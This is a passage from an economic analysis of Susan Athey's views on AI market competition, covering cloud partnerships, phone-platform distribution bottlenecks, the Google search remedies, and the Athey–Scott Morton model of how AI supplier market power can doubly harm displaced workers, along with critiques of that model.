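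The defense of partnerships is mostly a response to the agencies, not to Athey. She has not said that cloud providers should stop funding developers. Her slide concerns exclusivity, which a division of labor doesn't always require, as Anthropic's arrangements show, though an investor may still ask for some before spending billions on one developer's behalf. Barnett's complaint about timing does apply to Athey, because she wants enforcers to act early. They disagree about which mistake is worse. Blocking a harmless partnership may force a developer to find money elsewhere or do without, while allowing a harmful one may keep the market closed until the next change in technology. Valletti, opening the 2023 webinar, thought the experience of the past twenty years favored intervention. Barnett thinks the lack of demonstrated harm favors restraint, but the market is too young to provide evidence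 that would settle the matter.

Merger guidelines also leave a gap, because a company may be able to get what it wants from a startup without buying it. Cristina Caffarra raised this possibility in 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a model developer, and paid to license its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that this did count as a merger, then cleared it, partly because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes an inquiry that the two US agencies opened on 23 February 2026 into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, which would replace guidelines from 2000 that the previous administration had withdrawn. The topics include conditional dealing, information sharing and algorithmic pricing. The new guidance could cover some AI partnerships, because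 a cloud company that builds its own models competes with the developers it funds.

### The route to customers

Even a good model with fair access to cloud services still has to reach users. Athey and Scott Morton warn that mobile operating systems, productivity software and online platforms may become bottlenecks, because companies with substantial market power control many of them. Where such a company also supplies AI, or holds data that AI needs, they think entrants risk foreclosure, and even an efficient application may struggle to gain distribution, data and scale. For instance, a startup might write a better assistant for office work but find that it cannot read a customer's files as easily as the office software company's own assistant can.

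They warn of this but do not test it. Their model has a single AI supplier that sells directly to businesses, so it has no distributor and no entrant to shut out.

The owner of a phone system may have reason to block a good assistant, even though good software makes its phones more attractive. If an assistant can book the trip, send the message and pay the bill, its user has less reason to care which phone it runs on, much as Netscape's browser gave people less reason to care about Windows. The owner may therefore prefer a slightly worse phone to one that customers could easily replace. It may also have reasons unrelated to competition, because an assistant that can read every message and operate every application is a serious security risk. An enforcer would have to tell these motives apart. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) extends the worry to AI agents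 in general, which it says could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

Athey used this reasoning to forecast that a new entrant in mobile devices was as likely as it had been at any time in fifteen years. She told the 2025 summit that regulation to let AI companies compete fairly on existing phones was coming too slowly, and added, "I don't see how there's any other way."

OpenAI reached its chatbot customers without a device of its own, through a website and through apps on other companies' phones. Athey was presumably thinking of assistants that work across the whole phone, which an ordinary app cannot do without the system owner's permission. On that reading, events since the forecast partly support her. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a hardware startup co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, as one would expect from a company that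 thinks it needs its own device. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would underpin a new version of Siri, Apple's assistant. That agreement to share a model, between the owners of the two main phone systems, gives other AI companies a stronger reason to want their own hardware.

An acquisition is still a long way from a successful product. The chance of a new entrant has been small since the iPhone and Android took over the market, and Athey's forecast that it is now higher is hard to prove wrong, because she could be right even if nobody succeeds. Her reason for the forecast is more useful, and it would look weaker if Apple and Google gave outside assistants the same access as their own.

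A federal court has dealt with part of the distribution problem. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred the company from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying phone makers and browser companies for placement, partly because of competition from AI companies.

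The ban on exclusivity closely matches Athey's keynote because it stops an incumbent from locking up the partners an entrant needs. A phone maker that installs Gemini can now also install a rival's assistant. But Google can still pay for a good position, and a startup may not be able to match the offer. The ruling also does little to stop an operating system's owner from refusing outside assistants deep access to the phone, the obstacle in Athey's forecast. Apple was not a defendant in the case and can still decide what an assistant may do on an iPhone.

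Dennis Carlton, who shared the panel with Athey, warned that too much regulation could harm innovation. He added that if one country adopts guardrails for AI that another ignores, "you could be ceding competitive advantage to that other country". This is a weak objection to her views on mergers, because if the government stops one American company from buying another, both remain in the country. It is a stronger objection to the access rules she thought were coming too slowly, because those could impose costs on American phone makers that foreign ones escape. Athey shares some of his caution. At the Stigler Center she said that badly designed safety rules can harm competition without making anyone safer, and that agencies should fix those before they argue about real trade-offs.

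The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* finds little support in the research for regulation that assumes durable monopoly power or exclusionary "data moats". It argues that AI lets small firms enter many markets, and that open-source components and ordinary contracts already give them broad access to what they need. The Center therefore sees no clear need for mandatory access or data sharing, and prefers targeted enforcement of existing law. The paper mainly responds to regulators, and much of it is compatible with what Athey has said. She told the 2023 webinar that a small company could combine a ready-made model with its own modest data and get results that used to require far more. The Center also accepts that model development may remain concentrated.

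They differ most over distribution. Cheaper AI makes it easier for a startup to build an assistant, but the owner of a phone's operating system could still block it. Existing law can sometimes help, as it did against Google's exclusive contracts. But the government filed that case in October 2020 and didn't win remedies until almost five years later, and Athey described the opening created by a change in technology as brief.

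## What does she think happens to workers and prices if AI suppliers have market power?

Athey thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI could be harmed in two ways if its supplier has market power. Their wages fall when AI arrives, and high AI prices then prevent the drop in goods prices that would have made up for part of the loss. The second effect contradicts the usual economic reasoning that a high price for a labor-saving machine helps the workers it would replace, because employers buy fewer machines and keep more people. Athey and Scott Morton make this argument with a mathematical model in their 2025 paper.

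### A country that imports its AI

They model a country that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier. One sector of its economy, which the paper calls B, can use AI, and the other, A, cannot. Insurance could be an example of B, and care work of A. Both sectors employ skilled and unskilled workers. Insurers sell somewhat different products, and customers like having a choice. Anyone can start an insurer by paying a fixed license fee, F, which the government returns to households. New firms enter until the last one just covers its fixed costs.

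An insurer that adopts AI pays the supplier two fees. The usage fee, p, is a price per unit of AI, so it adds to the cost of every policy. The access fee, f, is a fixed price for using the AI at all. Adoption is all or nothing. An insurer that adopts still needs some skilled staff but no unskilled workers, so all unskilled workers move into care. Each extra care worker adds less than the one before, so unskilled wages fall. An insurer deciding whether to adopt has no reason to consider this fall in wages, or the fact that its fees leave the country.

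A boom in one industry can hurt people outside it, which economists call "Dutch disease". When a country finds oil, for example, the oil industry draws workers away from other jobs, and local services such as haircuts become more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton expect AI to push workers into those other jobs instead, so their main worry about those jobs is low pay.

### Double harm

Suppose the supplier starts with low fees. Unskilled workers lose their insurance jobs and earn less in care, but insurance becomes much cheaper. If the supplier then raises the usage fee, insurers charge more. If it raises the access fee, some insurers close and customers have less choice. As long as the fees don't rise too far, AI is still cheaper than the old method, so the surviving insurers don't rehire unskilled workers. Athey and Scott Morton call this double harm, because displaced workers still earn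 the lower wage and now pay more for insurance too.

Higher access fees lower the real wages of both skilled and unskilled workers if the two groups can easily do each other's jobs in care. But if care needs them in nearly fixed proportions, such as one nurse for every four aides, the aides may even gain from a higher fee. When insurers shrink, some of their skilled staff move into care and make the aides more useful.

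Athey and Scott Morton also find double harm in a simpler model, where the country trades both goods at world prices, but only if the AI-using industry changes its mix of workers twice. As AI gets cheaper, it first replaces mainly unskilled workers. Then it replaces skilled workers too, and the industry again relies on unskilled workers more than other industries do. At that stage, a higher AI price shrinks an industry that employs the unskilled workers AI has already hurt. If the mix changes only once, the usual reasoning holds and expensive AI helps these workers. In the abstract of the November 2025 version, they therefore say that they identify "conditions under which" market power leads to double harm.

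### What happens to the country as a whole

To compare the country's real income with AI and without it, they multiply three ratios:

welfare ratio = (old unit cost / new unit cost)^a × (F / (F + f))^(a/(s−1)) × (new income / old income)

The share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector is a, and the elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily customers switch between its products. The first ratio is the benefit of cheaper production. The second is the loss of variety. An access fee raises each firm's fixed costs from F to F + f, so the same spending supports fewer firms. Losing firms matters more when their products are very different (a low s). The third ratio is the change in national income, measured against the price of care. It includes wages and returned license fees but not the fees that go abroad.

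Athey and Scott Morton print the formula this way in the September 2025 version, but their equations for prices and entry imply that the income ratio should be raised to the power 1 + a/(s−1), because a poorer country also supports fewer firms. The correction makes little difference to the illustration below, which uses made-up numbers (a is 0.4, s is 3 and the old unit cost is 1). It compares cheap AI with AI sold by a monopolist that charges as much as insurers will pay.

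| | Cheap AI | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| New unit cost, including the usage fee | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Access fee | None | Equal to F |
| Unit-cost factor | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| Variety factor | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Income factor (assumed) | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Welfare ratio | 1.35 | 0.97 |

With cheap AI, the country is about 35% better off. With the monopolist, it is about 3% worse off than without AI (4% with the corrected power), even though each policy costs insurers a third less to produce. The income factors here are assumptions, but in the full model they would follow from the fees and wages.

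The same arithmetic roughly illustrates the double harm. If a displaced worker's wage falls by 30% in both cases, she is about 8% worse off with cheap AI, because insurance costs much less. She is about 29% worse off with the monopolist, because the loss of variety cancels most of the fall in costs.

### Why capping one fee may not help

The monopolist can't raise its fees forever, because an insurer can go back to the old method. Insurers that use AI earn just enough to cover F + f. One that drops AI saves f and can hire unskilled workers at their new, lower wage, but its costs per policy are higher, so it sells less. In this model its earnings before fixed costs equal F + f multiplied by (AI unit cost / unit cost without AI at the new wages)^(s−1). It still owes F. Insurers therefore keep using AI only if

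(AI unit cost / unit cost without AI at the new wages)^(s−1) ≤ F / (F + f)

In the example, the old method would cost 0.95 at the new wages. When f equals F, the right-hand side is one half, so the AI unit cost can be at most 0.71 times 0.95, or about 0.67, the figure in the table.

If the supplier charges right up to this limit, the first two factors of the welfare formula reduce to

(old unit cost / unit cost without AI at the new wages)^a

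which is (1/0.95)^0.4, or about 1.02. Neither fee appears in it. Customers get only the benefit of the lower wages that have made the old method cheaper, and the supplier takes the rest of the saving. The small gain that customers still enjoy therefore comes from the displaced workers' lower pay.

This is why a cap on one fee can fail. If a regulator forces the usage fee down until the unit cost is 0.5, the supplier can raise the access fee from F to about 2.6F. More insurers close, and the two factors still multiply to 1.02. If the regulator bans access fees instead, the supplier can raise the usage fee until the unit cost reaches 0.95. These figures hold wages fixed. A cap may still reduce the supplier's profit by forcing it to use a mix of fees it didn't choose, but it doesn't guarantee that the country gains.

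In textbook models, a monopolist that can charge for access usually keeps its usage fee low, because a fixed charge takes money from customers without making them buy less. That works when the number of customers is fixed, but here the access fee drives some firms out of business, so the supplier has reason to use both fees.

Athey and Scott Morton conclude that for gains to be broad, competition or regulation must bring both fees down as the real cost of AI falls, and displaced workers must find productive jobs elsewhere. They suggest that governments could spend more on health care and education and help people move into those fields, perhaps with AI assistants to make them more productive. They present this as a research agenda, as expected in an NBER volume, since the bureau's guidelines rule out policy recommendations.

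The adoption limit is a reason to do both at once. If a jobs program raises unskilled wages, producing without AI becomes more expensive, so the supplier can charge more for AI. The workers still benefit, but part of the public money goes abroad to the supplier. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that a country may lose the skills and organizations it needs to produce without AI. An insurer that can no longer process claims by hand can't credibly threaten to drop its supplier. They add that a hostile country could gain control of a dominant supplier and might pursue goals beyond profit.

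### How much the model assumes

Athey and Scott Morton assume market power in their model and estimate nothing. Their chapter mentions concentrated layers of the AI stack, but the formal model starts with a single supplier. The conference volume's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, slightly obscure this in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* by crediting the chapter with analyzing how fixed costs, network effects and data advantages push AI toward concentration. They had also asked all contributors to assume that AI matching a "country of geniuses in a data center" already exists, so the chapter is about a far more disruptive technology than the chatbots of 2025.

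Foreign ownership matters nearly as much. If the supplier's owners live in the country and spend their profits there, the fees no longer reduce national income, though they may still hurt workers. The model therefore fits countries that import AI better than it fits the United States. Athey and Scott Morton think it may also roughly describe a country whose own AI companies don't share their profits widely.

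Two simplifications affect the results. Households spend a fixed share of their income on insurance however expensive it gets, which makes high fees more profitable than they would be if people could spend a smaller share as prices rose. Also, neither good in the main model is traded, so the country would have to pay for its AI with some export outside the model.

The model also compares outcomes at one moment, with the technology already invented. Athey and Scott Morton concede that lower profits might slow innovation, but their formula has no term for that effect, so it can't show how far regulators should push the fees down.

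### Could expensive AI protect workers?

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how an AI monopolist with a social conscience should set its price. (Restrepo, a Yale economist, sits on the AI company Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) They start from a standard rule for the profit-maximizing price and add a term, M:

(price − marginal cost) / price = M / ε

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. A firm that cares only about profit has an M of 1. Concern for economic efficiency pushes M toward 0, at which the firm sells at cost. Concern for labor market stability pushes M up, for a time even above 1. If ε is 4 and the marginal cost is $1, the profit-maximizing price is $1.33. A firm with an M of 1.2 would charge $1.43, and one with an M of 0.5 would charge $1.14.

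So an AI supplier that cares only about profit and labor stability should at first charge more than a monopolist that cares only about profit. This looks like the opposite of double harm, mainly because the two models differ in how AI replaces people. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, AI and workers supply the same thing, so each unit of AI that the supplier holds back supports the wages of people doing that job. Athey and Scott Morton assume that an insurer either uses AI or doesn't, so a higher fee brings back no unskilled insurance jobs until it reaches the adoption limit. Actual firms differ, and some will always be close to the point where AI stops being profitable. A price rise would lead those firms to hire people again, so how much expensive AI protects workers depends on how many such firms there are.

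The two pairs also measure harm differently. Lehr and Restrepo's stability goal counts wage cuts but ignores cheaper products, on the theory that people notice wage cuts more. Athey and Scott Morton count both. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers gradually leave the affected jobs, so the case for a high price fades over time. Athey and Scott Morton's model has no such adjustment period.

They mostly agree on policy. Lehr and Restrepo applied their rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that an AI could do the work of each at half the cost of labor. In every occupation, the gain in efficiency far outweighed the concern about who loses. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI firm with market power does the most good by not exploiting it, except possibly in the very short run.

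In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), monopoly slows the adoption of AI and so narrows the gap in wages. But if the government uses taxes to protect the workers whom AI can replace, workers whose skills complement AI keep the most after tax when AI suppliers compete, less when a monopolist pays a partial tax on its profits, and least when it pays none. Protecting people through a high AI price is therefore more costly than combining cheap AI with redistribution, provided the government does redistribute.

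### Catherine Tucker's comment

Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT's Sloan School of Management, discussed the paper at the NBER conference in September 2025. Her *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (Tucker, 2025) is in the conference volume, which Agrawal and colleagues published a year later. In October 2025, she described the piece she wrote for the conference in the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI*.

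Tucker calls the worry a "double whammy": people lose their jobs, and then a monopolist charges so much for AI that they get none of the gains. She thinks this depends on how AI companies end up making money. People who worry about this seem to her to assume that everyone will pay a monthly subscription whose price "can just go up to infinity". As a counterexample, she cites the web of the late 1990s, when people feared that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a prominent place in its browser. In the end, advertising paid for much of the web, and barriers to entry for creative work fell. If advertising also pays for AI, the harm to consumers will depend largely on how much they dislike ads.

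This is a good reason not to generalize from one pricing model, but it applies better to chatbots than to the AI that Athey and Scott Morton study, which businesses buy. Advertising is unlikely to pay for software that processes an insurer's claims. AI suppliers can't raise their fees without limit either, because insurers would stop using the AI. Tucker treats sales to businesses as a separate possibility, in which the result depends on how competitive both the AI suppliers and their business customers are. This is close to Athey's own position.

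Tucker's doubts about the monopoly itself are harder to answer. She saw little evidence of large network effects or economies of scale in AI, and said that predictions from even two years earlier about how hard it would be to enter the market had proved completely wrong. Egan and colleagues support her with their finding that consumers treat AI services as close substitutes. Athey and Scott Morton could accept all this and still say that their model describes what a country stands to lose if competition fails.

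Tucker also said that many AI companies were charging by the query because their costs arise that way, without much thought about what would earn the most. If so, today's usage fees are a poor guide to what a supplier with market power would charge once it had worked out which pricing was most profitable. Tucker (2024) disclosed in *How does competition policy need to change in a world of artificial intelligence?* that she had consulted for many technology companies.

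### Competition among the firms that use AI

All insurers are alike in Athey and Scott Morton's main model, so all of them adopt AI or none do. Firooz and colleagues (2026) let firms differ, and find that the spread of AI can raise or lower concentration. Once enough firms use AI, new and smaller adopters take market share from the incumbents. Firooz and colleagues predict that adoption beyond today's level would probably make industries less concentrated, and that a subsidy of about 3% of adopters' revenue would be best for welfare. An access fee discourages this kind of entry because a fixed charge is hardest on small firms. Their result gives regulators another reason to watch access fees as well as the price per query.

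Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, worry that firms will adopt too much AI. A firm that replaces workers keeps the whole saving, but the workers' lost spending hurts all firms, so firms automate more than is good for them as a group. More competition can make this worse, because each firm then bears a smaller part of the lost spending. They mean competition among AI's customers, whereas Athey wants competition among its suppliers. But cheaper AI could still speed up automation, which they propose to slow with a tax.

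Lehr and Restrepo oppose taxes on AI use where AI suppliers have market power, because the price is already too high and a tax would raise it further. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the supplier could end up bearing a small tax instead. A supplier at the adoption limit already charges the most that firms will pay, so it would have to cut its fee to keep them, and money that used to go abroad would go to the government. A supplier charging less than this maximum can pass some of the tax on, and Lehr and Restrepo's objection then applies.
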